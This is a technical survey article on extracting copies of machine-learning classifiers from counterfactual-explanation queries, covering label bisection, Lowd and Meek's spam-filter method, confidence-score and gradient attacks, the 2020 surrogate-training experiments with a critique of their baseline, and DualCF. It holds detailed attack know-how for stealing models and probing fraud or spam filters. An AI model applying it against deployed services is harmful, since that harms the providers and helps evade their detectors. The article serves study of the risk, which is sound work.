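# Model extraction from counterfactual explanation queries

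## Counterfactual explanations and model copying before 2020

In model extraction, an outsider copies a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its answers, without access to its parameters or training data. The original is called the target model, and the copy is called the surrogate. Companies have a commercial reason to prevent copying, since a customer who pays for each answer can stop paying once they have a copy. They may also have a security reason, because a fraudster with a copy of a fraud detector can test schemes in private until one passes.

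A counterfactual explanation tells a person what change to their data would have altered a model's decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using these explanations for automated decisions under European data protection law. In its example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have brought an offer. The explanation gives the applicant something to act on, but it also reveals an input close to the boundary between the model's refusals and approvals. An outsider who collects enough of these inputs can trace the boundary and rebuild the model.

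### A lender with two criteria

Suppose a lender considers annual income x1 and savings x2, both in units of £10,000, and approves a loan when 3·x1 + 4·x2 is at least 10. An applicant at (1, 1), with £10,000 of each, scores 7 and is refused. An applicant at (2, 2) scores 14 and gets the loan. The decision boundary is the surface in the space of inputs where the decision changes, which for this lender is the straight line 3·x1 + 4·x2 = 10. A linear model with more features also has a flat boundary. A neural network's boundary usually bends. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, so its boundary consists of flat pieces, each at right angles to an axis.

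A counterfactual for the applicant at (1, 1) is a nearby point that would get approval. There are many such points, including (2, 1), (1, 1.75) and (1.36, 1.48), which all score exactly 10. In *DualCF*, Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) write the search for the closest counterfactual as an optimisation problem that minimises the distance d(x, c) over all points c for which the model's decision differs from its decision on the query x.

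The closest counterfactual depends on how distance is measured. Under Euclidean distance it is (1.36, 1.48), which lies 0.6 away from the applicant at a right angle to the boundary. Under Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute changes, it is (1, 1.75), because savings carry the larger weight and changing them alone gives the smallest total. Wachter and colleagues preferred a third measure, Manhattan distance with each feature divided by its median absolute deviation, which reflects how widely that feature varies in the population. If income has a deviation of 2 and savings a deviation of 1, an extra £10,000 of income adds a distance of 0.5 and an extra £7,500 of savings adds 0.75, so the closest counterfactual moves to (2, 1). Depending on the measure, the lender could truthfully tell the same applicant to earn more, save more, or do some of both.

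They chose the weighted Manhattan distance because it penalizes changes less in features that vary a lot, is little affected by a few extreme values in the data, and tends to yield counterfactuals that alter only a few features, which are easier to explain to people. To illustrate how much the choice of distance matters, they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades and asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. With plain Euclidean distance, some of the counterfactuals contained impossible grade-point averages, including a negative one. With the weighted Manhattan distance, the counterfactuals kept the grade-point average and changed the entrance-exam score. For Black students, they also changed race, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on it.

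For a neural network the condition "the decision must differ" is awkward to impose directly, so Wachter and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. They minimise

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original input, x′ the candidate counterfactual, f(x′) the model's score for it, y′ the score one wants and λ a number that sets how heavily a wrong score counts. They then raise λ until the result is close enough to the target. For the lender, with a wanted score of 10 and squared Euclidean distance, λ = 1 gives the point (1.35, 1.46), whose score of 9.88 is still a refusal. At λ = 10 the score is 9.99, and as λ grows the solution approaches (1.36, 1.48). A program of this kind has to stop somewhere, so its counterfactuals tend to lie next to the boundary and not precisely on it. When Wachter and colleagues asked for a diabetes risk score of 0.5, their printed counterfactuals came out at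 0.51.

A label query returns only the decision. For example, if someone submits the point (1, 1), the lender answers "refused". A counterfactual query returns a point such as (1.36, 1.48) and reveals two decisions, because the recipient learns that the lender refuses the original point and approves the new one. A recourse API accepts a person's data and returns changes that would produce a favourable decision, so anyone who can submit data to it can make counterfactual queries.

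### What counts as a good copy

*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) distinguishes two goals an attacker may have in building a surrogate of a target model. In theft, the attacker wants a surrogate that predicts real outcomes as well as the target does, so the measure is accuracy, the share of decisions that match the true outcome. In reconnaissance, the attacker wants to know what the target will decide, including its mistakes, so the measure is fidelity, the share of a reference set of inputs on which the surrogate and the target make the same decision.

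Take a crude surrogate that approves whenever x1 + x2 is at least 3, and five applicants whose later behaviour happens to be known.

| Applicant (x1, x2) | Target model: 3·x1 + 4·x2 | Surrogate: x1 + x2 | Would repay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 7, refuse | 2, refuse | no |
| (2, 1) | 10, approve | 3, approve | yes |
| (0, 2.5) | 10, approve | 2.5, refuse | no |
| (3, 0) | 9, refuse | 3, approve | yes |
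| (2, 2) | 14, approve | 4, approve | yes |

The two models agree on three applicants out of five, so fidelity is 60%. The target model's accuracy is also 60%, because it misclassifies the applicants at (0, 2.5) and (3, 0). The surrogate classifies all five correctly, so it would be useful to a thief who wants accurate predictions, but poor for predicting the lender's decisions.

Functional equivalence, the strictest standard, requires the surrogate and target model to give identical decisions on every possible input. The rule 6·x1 + 8·x2 ≥ 20 meets this standard because doubling every number in the lender's rule changes no decision. An attacker who sees only decisions can therefore recover the lender's numbers only up to a common factor. Perfect fidelity on a reference set is a weaker standard. If the table left out the applicants at (0, 2.5) and (3, 0), the crude surrogate would score 100%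 and still be wrong about both.

Fidelity also depends on the reference set. If applicants are drawn evenly from the square where income and savings both run from 0 to 4, the two rules disagree only on a sliver along the boundary, and fidelity rises from 60% to about 96%. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, therefore reported fidelity both on realistic test data and on inputs drawn evenly from the whole space. One of their copies, of a decision tree for spam email, matched the original on 100% of the evenly drawn inputs but only 87.2% of the realistic ones.

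### The price of a boundary point in labels

An attacker can copy a simple model from labels alone, given enough queries. Suppose the attacker knows that the lender refuses (1, 1) and approves (2, 2). The decision changes somewhere on the segment between them. The midpoint (1.5, 1.5) scores 10.5 and is approved, so the change lies in the half nearer to (1, 1). The next midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), is refused. Each label halves the remaining stretch, so ten labels locate the boundary to within 1/1024 of the original distance. Here they place both coordinates of the crossing between 1.4277 and 1.4287, and the true value is 10/7, about 1.4286. Ten more labels would narrow the gap to about a millionth of the original distance, so an attacker who has a point on each side needs few queries to locate the crossing precisely.

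One boundary point doesn't determine the slope, since any number of lines pass through it. The attacker has to search again in another direction, for example from (1, 1) towards the approved point (4, 1). With another ten labels, the attacker estimates that crossing at about (2.0005, 1). On the line through the two estimates, x2 falls by 0.748 for each unit increase in x1, and the true figure is 0.75. Including the three end points, the attacker has used 23 labels to make a close copy of the lender's model.

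With d features, d suitably placed points determine a linear boundary. At this precision, each point takes about ten labels to find, so the boundary takes about 10·d labels, or 200 for a model with twenty features. A curved boundary takes more because its slope differs from place to place. A query for the closest counterfactual returns one boundary point immediately, so it replaces about ten labels. The direction from the query to the counterfactual might also reveal something about the slope. Exact recovery of a linear model's weights from counterfactuals followed in 2026.

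In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) had turned searches like these into an algorithm that works on any linear classifier and finds the slope more efficiently. Applied to the lender, it works as follows.

1. The attacker starts from the approved point (2, 2) and changes its features one at a time to those of the refused point. The point (1, 2) still gets approval and (1, 1) does not, so the last feature changed, savings, must matter, and more of it must help. Since only proportions count, the attacker sets its weight to 1.
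2. With income held at 1, bisection on savings finds the boundary at 1.75.
3. The attacker lowers savings by exactly 1, to (1, 0.75). This applicant now falls short by a known amount.
4. The attacker raises income until the decision changes, which happens at 2.33. An extra 4/3 of income makes up for the missing 1 of savings, so income has three quarters of the weight.

The result is the rule 0.75·x1 + x2 ≥ 2.5, which is the lender's rule divided by four. Each additional feature takes one more search along its own axis. Lowd and Meek proved that the method finds each weight to within any chosen relative error in a polynomial number of queries, given a lower limit on each weight's size relative to the others.

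Lowd and Meek's attacker was a spammer who copied the filter only as a means of getting messages past it. The spammer wants the smallest change that gets a blocked message through, measured by a weighted sum of the absolute changes to its features. This is the closest-counterfactual problem, which a recourse API solves on request. With suitable weights, the sum is the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommended twelve years later. Lowd and Meek showed that for a linear filter with continuous features, the spammer need only alter the feature whose weight in the filter is largest relative to its weight in the sum, and they used label queries to find that feature.

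Features that are only present or absent, such as words in an email, make a model harder to extract. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given feature of this kind can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, so in general an attacker cannot expect to learn the whole model quickly. A spammer doesn't need the whole model, however, because if all changes count equally, a polynomial number of queries is enough to find a message that gets past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

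### Confidence scores

Tramèr and colleagues found that by 2016 the commercial prediction services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all returned precise confidence values as well as labels. They also found that, for several common kinds of model, these values let someone copy the model without searching for its decision boundary.

Logistic regression, a standard model in credit scoring and medicine, turns a weighted sum s into a probability by the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). Anyone who receives the probability can invert the formula to find s. Suppose the lender publishes its probability of approval, with s = 3·x1 + 4·x2 − 10. A query at (0, 0) returns about 0.000045, which corresponds to s = −10. A query at (1, 0) gives s = −7, so the weight of income is 3, and one at (0, 1) gives s = −6, so the weight of savings is 4. These three queries reveal the complete model, even though none of them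 is near the boundary.

In general, this equation solving takes d + 1 queries for d features. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average across their test models, and the copies made the same decisions as the originals on every input they tested. They estimated that such an attack on Google's service would cost less than ten US cents. The equations for neural networks have no neat solution, but an attacker can fit a surrogate to them numerically. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries gave a surrogate with 99.96% fidelity on test data.

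Decision trees need another approach, because every input that ends in the same leaf gets the same confidence value and there is no equation to solve. Tramèr and colleagues used this value to identify the leaf. Their path-finding attack starts from one input and varies a single feature by bisection to find the thresholds where the value changes, which bound the leaf in that direction. After repeating the search for every feature, the attacker steps across each threshold into a neighbouring leaf and begins again. On BigML, they used 1,722 queries to recover a 26-leaf tree trained on German credit data. A variant that sent incomplete inputs and explored the tree from the top down needed 1,150. They had trained the target models themselves in their own accounts. The method can miss a threshold between two leaves that have the same confidence value.

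The obvious defence is to stop publishing confidence values. When Tramèr and colleagues tested this on their linear models, Lowd and Meek's method, which needs only labels, took about 2,050 queries on average. That is fifty times as many as equation solving, and about fifty for each unknown parameter in the model. Adaptive retraining needed fewer queries to produce an approximate copy. In this method, the attacker trains a surrogate on a first batch of labels, queries the points where the surrogate is least certain, and retrains it. After 827 queries on average, the surrogates agreed with the target model on more than 99% of tested inputs. Withholding confidence values therefore increased the number of queries needed but did not prevent extraction, at least for linear models. Tramèr and colleagues did not try to copy trees from labels alone.

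### One gradient for a linear model

Confidence values were a by-product of prediction. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) instead studied gradients, which a company might release to explain its model. A gradient lists how fast the model's output changes as each input feature changes, and it underlies the heat maps that show which pixels influenced an image classifier.

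For a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere and equals the weights. The lender's score rises by 3 for each unit of income and by 4 for each unit of savings for every applicant, so a single gradient query returns (3, 4). To locate the boundary, the attacker also needs to know how far the model's output at one point is above or below the threshold.

The harder result concerns neural networks with one hidden layer of h units, in which each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on only if it is positive. Milli and colleagues proved that O(h log h) queries are enough, with high probability, to recover a functionally equivalent network, regardless of the number of input features. Each query returns both the output value and the gradient. The proof assumes that the hidden units' weight vectors are linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units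 than inputs.

Each hidden unit switches on or off at a flat surface in the input space, and the gradient is constant between these surfaces. The attacker again uses bisection, searching along a random line for the points where the gradient jumps. At each jump one unit has switched on or off, so the difference between the gradients on the two sides is that unit's weights, up to a plus or minus sign. Once the attacker has found all h units, solving a system of linear equations in the output values determines the signs.

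Gradients greatly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. For example, a network with 100 inputs and 10 hidden units has 1,010 parameters. Each gradient contains 100 numbers, so the attacker needs at least about ten gradient queries, and the method comes within a logarithmic factor of that minimum. If each query returns only the output value, which is a single number, the attacker needs on the order of a thousand queries.

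In experiments, gradient queries also reduced the number of queries needed to copy larger models, though the savings were smaller for the largest. A surrogate for a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries for output values. For two bigger image networks, the saving was about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do, made practically no difference. Accuracy here is measured against the true labels, so these results are more relevant to stealing an accurate model than to reproducing the target's exact decisions.

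Few lenders would give an applicant a gradient to explain a decision. Aïvodji and colleagues say that gradients are hard to interpret for tabular data, which lending decisions rely on. Counterfactuals suit tabular data well and, like gradients, contain one number for every feature.

### The disagreement of 2017 to 2019

Researchers debated whether counterfactuals endanger a model's secrecy before they tested it experimentally. Wachter and colleagues saw counterfactuals as a way around two obstacles to explaining algorithms. Companies resisted giving explanations, partly because they feared for trade secrets and partly because people might game the system. A full account of a large model's workings would also mean little to most applicants, since even Wachter and colleagues' small network for law students had 941 weights.

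They argued that a counterfactual avoids the difficulty because it describes how a decision depended on external facts, such as income, without describing the model's internal logic. They designed it to contain the minimum information needed to alter the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right of access to information about automated decisions but requires that right to be balanced against trade secrets. Under the previous law, companies generally did not have to disclose source code, formulas or weights. Because a counterfactual contains none of these, nor anyone else's data, they considered it "less likely to infringe on trade secrets" than explanations that reveal the model's internal logic.

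That comparative claim is reasonable for a single applicant with a single explanation. The applicant at (1, 1) who is told to "save £7,500 more" learns one point on the boundary, which does not show how the lender weighs income. But Wachter and colleagues also wanted companies to give counterfactuals for favourable as well as unfavourable decisions, and they thought several varied counterfactuals were often more helpful than the closest one alone. Both recommendations help the applicant, and both reveal more boundary points. They do not discuss in their paper what someone could do with many such points.

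Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions*, did consider model copying. They worried that counterfactuals "leak information about decision boundaries" more than other kinds of explanation do. They pointed out that the values in a counterfactual for a decision tree are the exact thresholds at which the tree splits. For a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a case by its resemblance to stored examples, the values are points from the training data. They still valued counterfactuals for exposing faults and bias in a model, and had built a system that explained the decisions of credit-scoring trees in conversation. One of their explanations showed that an applicant would have done better with no savings account than with a modest one, and another showed that a woman would have received a different decision as a man.

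In another of their examples, an applicant who had asked to borrow £836 learned that the loan would have been approved for £663 or less, or for an amount between £883 and £1,285. This one answer revealed three thresholds. An attacker who saw only the labels would need 14 bisection steps to locate one of them to the nearest pound in a range of £16,384, and might miss the refusals between £663 and £883 because bisection assumes that the decision changes only once in the range.

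Sokol and Flach asked how many explanations, of how many data points, it would take to steal all or part of a model, but they gave no estimate and left the question to future work. Looking back in 2022, Wang and colleagues still found no consensus among researchers. Some stressed that a single explanation reveals little, while others stressed how much a series of them can reveal together. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Sokol and Flach were worried about explanations accumulating, whereas Wachter and colleagues had considered one person at a time. The size of the effect was first measured in 2020, when Aïvodji and colleagues trained surrogate models on queries and their counterfactuals.

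## 2020: training a surrogate on queries and their counterfactuals

Aïvodji and colleagues tested an attack that treats counterfactuals as extra training examples. It doesn't depend on the type of model, and its goal is fidelity. It has four steps.

1. The attacker assembles a set of inputs to query, using whatever they know about the people in the target's training data.
2. They submit each input and record the decision and the counterfactual.
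3. They label each counterfactual with the opposite decision, which takes no further query.
4. They train a surrogate on the queries and counterfactuals together, as in any classification task.

Suppose an attacker queries the lender from the previous section at (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the lender returns the closest counterfactual to each point under Euclidean distance. The attacker then has four training examples.

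| Input (x1, x2) | Label | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | refuse | query |
| (1.36, 1.48) | approve | counterfactual of (1, 1) |
| (2, 2) | approve | query |
| (1.51, 1.35) | refuse | counterfactual of (2, 2) |

The two queries alone are compatible with a surrogate that approves whenever x1 + x2 is at least 3. The counterfactuals rule out this surrogate and every other linear surrogate that gives income and savings equal weight, because the approved counterfactual totals 2.84 and the refused one totals more, 2.86. A linear surrogate that fits all four examples has to give savings at least 15% more weight than income, and the target model gives it 33% more.

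With one counterfactual per query, the training set always contains equal numbers of each decision. If a model gives the same decision to 80% of applicants, 1,000 label queries yield about 800 examples of that decision and 200 of the other. Their counterfactuals add 800 examples of the rarer decision and 200 of the common one, making 1,000 of each. A surrogate trained on the labels alone can be right 80% of the time by always giving the common decision, but on the balanced set this strategy is right only half the time. The exact balance requires the company to provide counterfactuals for favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones (two-sided counterfactuals), which Aïvodji and colleagues assumed it does.

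The attacker can also send all the queries at once, because they choose every input in advance, unlike in bisection, where each query depends on the previous answer. They can divide the batch among several accounts, which makes the attack harder to detect by monitoring queries.

The method does not use the fact that a counterfactual usually lies near the decision boundary. The surrogate learns only that the counterfactual belongs to the other class, so it may place its boundary midway between the query and the counterfactual. This error, called boundary shift, motivated the next attack, in 2022.

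### Diverse counterfactuals

Aïvodji and colleagues generated their counterfactuals with DiCE, an open-source program that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, had introduced. DiCE can return several counterfactuals for the same person, so that someone who can't act on one suggestion might be able to act on another. For an input x and a wanted decision y, it looks for k counterfactuals c1 to ck that minimise

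(1/k)·Σ loss(f(ci), y) + (λ1/k)·Σ dist(ci, x) − λ2·diversity(c1, …, ck)

The first two terms penalise a wrong decision and distance from the original input, as in Wachter and colleagues' formula, and the third rewards differences among the counterfactuals. Diversity is the determinant of a matrix whose entry for each pair of counterfactuals is 1/(1 + the distance between them). For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 when they are identical, 0.75 when D is 1, and close to 1 when they are far apart. Without this term, the best two counterfactuals for the applicant at (1, 1) would usually be the same point, whereas with it one might increase savings and the other income. Mothilal and colleagues set λ1 to 0.5 and λ2 to 1 after comparing different values.

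The DiCE loss function tends to push counterfactuals past the boundary. When the wanted decision is approval, the loss is max(0, 1 − s), where s is the model's output before conversion to a probability. The loss reaches zero only once s reaches 1, a probability of 73%. Suppose the lender uses the logistic regression from the previous section, with s = 3·x1 + 4·x2 − 10, and measures distance as the sum of absolute changes. The closest counterfactual for (1, 1) is then (1, 1.75), but the DiCE formula gives (1, 2), which overstates the savings the applicant needs by £2,500.

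Some of DiCE's suggestions in the extraction experiments were much further from the original input. In one example, the target model predicted that a 33-year-old woman with no capital gains earned at most $50,000. One of her two counterfactuals had a white-collar job, a capital loss of $4,333 and a capital gain of $99,985. This counterfactual gives an attacker a correctly labelled point, but probably not one that shows where the boundary is.

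Mothilal and colleagues evaluated their counterfactuals with a small copying experiment, though they weren't studying model extraction. To approximate what a person could learn from an explanation, they trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on the original input and its counterfactuals, between 2 and 11 examples in all. They then tested how well it predicted the model's decisions on 1,000 random points nearby, using F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives found, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. With four counterfactuals on census data, the classifier scored 0.44 on the points closest to the original input. LIME, an explanation method that fits a linear model to 5,000 samples around the input, scored 0.19. By this measure, a set of counterfactuals is a good explanation if someone can use it to reconstruct the model's behaviour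 around one person, which is what an attacker wants to do for the whole input space.

### The experiments

Aïvodji and colleagues used three public datasets:

- **Adult Income** has records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year from 11 attributes.
- **COMPAS** covers 7,214 offenders in Florida, with 8 attributes. The model predicts whether they will reoffend within two years.
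- **Default Credit** contains 29,986 of the 30,000 Taiwanese card customers in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016). The model predicts from 23 attributes whether they will default.

They trained a target model on 67% of each dataset, kept 16.5% for testing, and gave the attacker the remaining 16.5% as a pool of possible queries. The targets were small neural networks, but the paper is inconsistent about their size. According to the text, the networks for Adult and COMPAS had two hidden layers, of 75 and 50 neurons, and the one for Default Credit had a single hidden layer of 50. The table of architectures lists an additional first layer of 100 neurons for all three. On test data, the targets were 84.7% accurate on Adult, 66.3% on COMPAS and 80.7% on Default Credit.

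The attacker made 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 queries, and each fidelity figure is an average over ten random draws of queries. These counts exclude the computation that the company's software does to answer each query, which for DiCE can be up to 5,000 optimisation steps. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 attacks that exploit explanations, recommends that studies state whether they count queries or this computation. The number of queries is the relevant measure for someone who pays per query.

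Aïvodji and colleagues considered three levels of knowledge about the training data. In the most favourable case for the attacker, the queries are real records from the pool. In the second, the attacker knows how common each value of each attribute is (the marginal distributions) but not which values occur together. The attacker then draws each attribute separately, which may produce implausible records, such as a teenager with a doctorate. In the third, the attacker draws every attribute uniformly from its range. They tested the last two cases only on Adult. The ranges in the table cover four variants, which differ in whether the attacker knows the target's architecture and whether DiCE uses the training data.

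| Dataset and source of queries | 100 queries | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, real records | 89.0–89.4% | 91.8–92.4% | 92.2–93.6% | 94.2–94.9% |
| COMPAS, real records | 87.1–89.1% | 89.6–91.3% | 92.0–92.9% | 92.4–93.9% |
| Default Credit, real records | 96.9–97.2% | 97.5–98.0% | 97.8–98.4% | 98.0–98.6% |
| Adult, marginal distributions | 86.2–86.5% | 89.1–90.0% | 91.7–92.1% | 92.6–93.5% |
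| Adult, uniform draws | 81.6–82.3% | 82.6–84.3% | 83.7–85.8% | 83.7–85.8% |

Knowing the marginal distributions is nearly as good as having real records, with a difference of only one or two percentage points at 1,000 queries. An attacker could estimate many of the marginals from published statistics. Uniform draws do much worse. For example, they give almost every invented person a large capital gain, which few real people have, so the surrogate learns about regions of the input space that hardly matter for test data from real people. For two of the four variants in the last row, the published fidelity and accuracy are the same at 500 and 1,000 queries, to two decimal places. Either the surrogates had stopped improving or the paper's table contains a copying error.

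The surrogates trained on real records also predicted true outcomes almost as accurately as the targets did. With 1,000 queries, they reached about 84% accuracy on Adult and 80.5% on Default Credit, and on COMPAS they were slightly more accurate than the target.

Knowing the architecture made little difference. An attacker without this knowledge tried five candidate networks and kept the one with the highest fidelity, which was usually within a percentage point of the informed attacker's. But one candidate always had the same layer sizes as the target and differed only in its training settings, and the other four were similar networks. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the attack works when, for example, the target is a decision tree and the attacker trains a neural network.

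Aïvodji and colleagues tried three, five and seven counterfactuals per query on Adult, and fidelity rose with the number. At 1,000 queries, however, the improvement was small. With five counterfactuals per query and various settings of DiCE's proximity and diversity weights, fidelity ranged from about 94.4% to 95.5%, compared with 94.2% to 94.9% for a single counterfactual. The attacker received 6,000 labelled points instead of 2,000 and gained at most about one percentage point. Higher weights tended to improve fidelity. Using several counterfactuals per query also unbalanced the training set, because each query then contributed one example of its own class and several of the other.

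### The comparison with 8,059 labels

Aïvodji and colleagues also trained surrogates on labels alone, using the attacker's entire pool, to show how much counterfactuals help. On Adult, this baseline reached a fidelity of only 81.28% with 8,059 labels. The counterfactual attack exceeded that with 100 queries. Even an attacker who drew inputs uniformly exceeded it with 1,000, so the paper claims that counterfactuals can beat a conventional attack with eight times as many labels and full knowledge of the data distribution. Oksuz and colleagues repeated the claim in their 2026 review.

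The baseline's accuracy suggests that something went wrong in its training, because always predicting the larger class would have been about as accurate. On Adult its accuracy was 76.06%, and 76.07% of people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, according to the University of Toronto's documentation, *The Adult dataset*. On Default Credit its accuracy was 77.86%. In OpenML's public copy of that data, *dataset_default_of_credit_card_clients* (2024), 23,364 of the 30,000 customers (77.88%) are in the larger class. The version used in the experiments is missing 14 customers, which can't change this share by more than 0.04 percentage points.

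The baseline most likely predicted the same class for nearly everyone in both datasets. A classifier could match the majority share by chance on one dataset, but is unlikely to come within 0.02 points of it on both. The baseline also has exactly the same fidelity and accuracy on these datasets whether or not the attacker knows the target's architecture. Different networks would rarely agree so closely unless they all gave the same constant answer.

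The fidelity figures are also consistent with this explanation. A constant predictor agrees with the target whenever the target gives the common answer, so a fidelity of 81.28% would mean that the Adult target put 18.7% of people in the higher income class. The true share is 23.9%, but a model with 84.7% accuracy would produce 18.7% if it wrongly put about 10% of all the people in the data in the lower class and about 5% in the higher class. Rerunning the published code and counting the baseline's answers would show whether the explanation is correct.

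A constant predictor learns only which of the target's decisions is more common, so its fidelity shows how much agreement is possible on unbalanced data without learning anything more. The next table uses this baseline as the zero point for fidelity and shows how much of its disagreement with the target remains after 1,000 counterfactual queries.

| Surrogate | Fidelity | Disagreement with target | Share of the constant predictor's disagreement |
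|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, constant answer | 81.3% | 18.7% | 100% |
| Adult, uniform draws | 83.7–85.8% | 14.3–16.3% | 76–87% |
| Adult, marginal distributions | 92.6–93.5% | 6.5–7.4% | 35–40% |
| Adult, real records | 94.2–94.9% | 5.1–5.8% | 27–31% |
| Default Credit, constant answer | 88.5% | 11.5% | 100% |
| Default Credit, real records | 98.0–98.6% | 1.4–2.0% | 12–17% |

With real records or marginal distributions, the attack still works well. On Default Credit it eliminates more than four fifths of the disagreement, and on Adult it eliminates about 70% with real records. But an attacker who knows nothing about the data eliminates at most a quarter. That attacker's surrogate has a fidelity of around 85%, only 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points better than giving everyone the same answer. The claim about eight times as many labels is based on that small margin.

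The same caution applies to accuracy on Default Credit. The target is less than three points more accurate than a model that always gives the same answer, so a surrogate could match the target's accuracy without copying much of its behavior.

Aïvodji and colleagues don't explain why the baseline did so badly. The architecture wasn't the cause, since the targets were similar networks and learned to distinguish the classes, though from about four times as many records. One likely cause is class imbalance, since about four fifths of the labels on Adult were the same. Another is the training penalty on large weights, because a network whose weights have shrunk to zero predicts the same class for everyone. If imbalance was the cause, part of the counterfactuals' apparent advantage came from balancing the training set rather than from revealing the boundary. An attacker with only labels can get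 the same benefit by oversampling the rarer class, as Mothilal and colleagues did when they trained their own models.

COMPAS allows a better comparison because its classes are closer in size. In Mothilal and colleagues' version of the data, 55% of people did not reoffend. The baseline, trained on 1,192 labels, reached an accuracy of 61% to 65%, which is better than always predicting the larger class. Its fidelity was 71.4% with the target's own architecture and 85.0% with the best of the five alternatives, which suggests that the training settings mattered a great deal. The counterfactual attack reached 87% to 89% fidelity with 100 queries, each of which supplies two labelled points, so it did better with 200 points than the baseline did with 1,192. This is the paper's best evidence that counterfactuals contribute more than additional labels do, although a better-trained baseline might have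 narrowed the gap. At 1,000 queries the surrogates reached 92% to 94% fidelity, but the attacker then had 2,000 labelled points, more than the baseline.

Later results on Adult confirm that attackers can do better than 81% without explanations. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copied five types of model with 1,000 queries each. The best attack without explanations reached 86% to 90% fidelity for four of the five types and 75% for decision trees. These results make the 2020 baseline's 81% from 8,059 labels look low, but they don't show exactly what it should have achieved. The 2026 targets were not neural networks and returned probabilities as well as labels, and the surrogate was always of the same type as the target.

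Oksuz and colleagues argue that such an attack should be compared with an attacker who has the same background knowledge and number of queries but no explanations. For the 2020 experiments, that would mean training a surrogate on only the labels of the same 1,000 inputs, with the classes reweighted so that it can't do well by always predicting the same class. A second control would give the attacker 2,000 labels, as many labelled points as 1,000 counterfactual queries provide.

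## 2022: using the counterfactual of a counterfactual

Wang and colleagues designed DualCF in 2022 to correct boundary shift, the 2020 attack's tendency to place the surrogate's boundary midway between a query and its counterfactual. The attacker sends each counterfactual back to the service as a query and receives a second counterfactual on the other side of the boundary. The attacker then trains the surrogate on both counterfactuals.

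### Boundary shift

Suppose a lender looks only at income, in thousands of pounds, and approves everyone at 10 or above. An attacker queries the lender with an income of 2, gets a refusal and receives the counterfactual 10.1. These two examples don't show where between 2 and 10.1 the decision changes. A surrogate that puts the threshold at the midpoint, 6.05, approves everyone with an income between 6.05 and 10, whom the lender would refuse. The surrogate's threshold is 3.95 too low, even though the counterfactual was only 0.1 above the true threshold.

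To correct the error, the attacker queries the lender at 10.1. The lender approves, and the nearest point it would refuse is just below 10, say 9.9. A surrogate that takes the midpoint of 9.9 and 10.1 puts the threshold at 10.

Surrogates tend to place their boundary midway between the nearest examples of the two classes. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved a related result for linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss, a standard method. If a linear boundary can separate the two classes, training moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example on either side. For the examples at 2 and 10.1, that boundary is the midpoint, 6.05. A real surrogate will not land exactly there, because the theorem describes where training ends up after a very long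 time, and other training algorithms, such as Adam, can end up elsewhere. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, also explain boundary shift by the margin.

With a single feature, the attacker can correct the 2020 attack's error by also querying an approved applicant at 15. The lender returns about 9.9, so the training set again contains 9.9 and 10.1. With more features, the counterfactuals of different queries usually land on different parts of the boundary, and the error can rotate the surrogate's boundary as well as shift it. The lender with two criteria, which approves when 3·x1 + 4·x2 is at least 10, gave the 2020 attacker two refusals and two approvals. The line with the widest margin between them gives income a negative weight. It matches the lender's decisions on about 62% of the square where both features run from 0 to 4, worse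 than the 74% that a surrogate would get by approving everyone. DualCF also uses two counterfactual queries and can recover this lender's rule exactly.

### The algorithm

DualCF has four steps.

1. The attacker chooses a set of inputs x.
2. They query each x and receive a counterfactual c, which has the opposite decision.
3. They query each c and receive its counterfactual c′, which has the same decision as x.
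4. They train a surrogate on the pairs (c, c′) and discard x.

A variant, DualCFX, keeps x as a third training example. The pairs cover only the area near the boundary, so a flexible surrogate such as a neural network might behave oddly elsewhere, and the original queries help prevent that. In the one-feature example, adding the refusal at 2 leaves the threshold at 10, because 9.9 is still the nearest refusal.

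DualCF always produces equal numbers of examples of each decision, but DualCFX does not, because x and c′ belong to the same class. If 80% of 1,000 initial queries get the same decision, DualCFX yields 1,800 examples of that decision and 1,200 of the other.

The 2020 method can send all its queries at once, but this one has to wait for the first round's answers before sending the second. The second round also consists of counterfactuals that the service itself returned, so a provider that keeps a record of them could look for them among new queries.

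### Keeping pairs together in training

Training programs usually adjust a model after each small batch of examples. Wang and colleagues require both members of each pair to be in the same batch. The example of the lender whose model uses one feature shows why.

A surrogate whose weight and intercept both start at zero gives every applicant a 50% chance of approval. With the logistic loss, the approved example at 10.1 raises the weight by 5.05 and the intercept by 0.5, each multiplied by the step size. The refused example at 9.9 lowers them by 4.95 and 0.5, multiplied by the same step size. When both examples are in the same batch, the intercept changes cancel and the weight rises by only 0.1 times the step size, entirely because of the difference between the two points.

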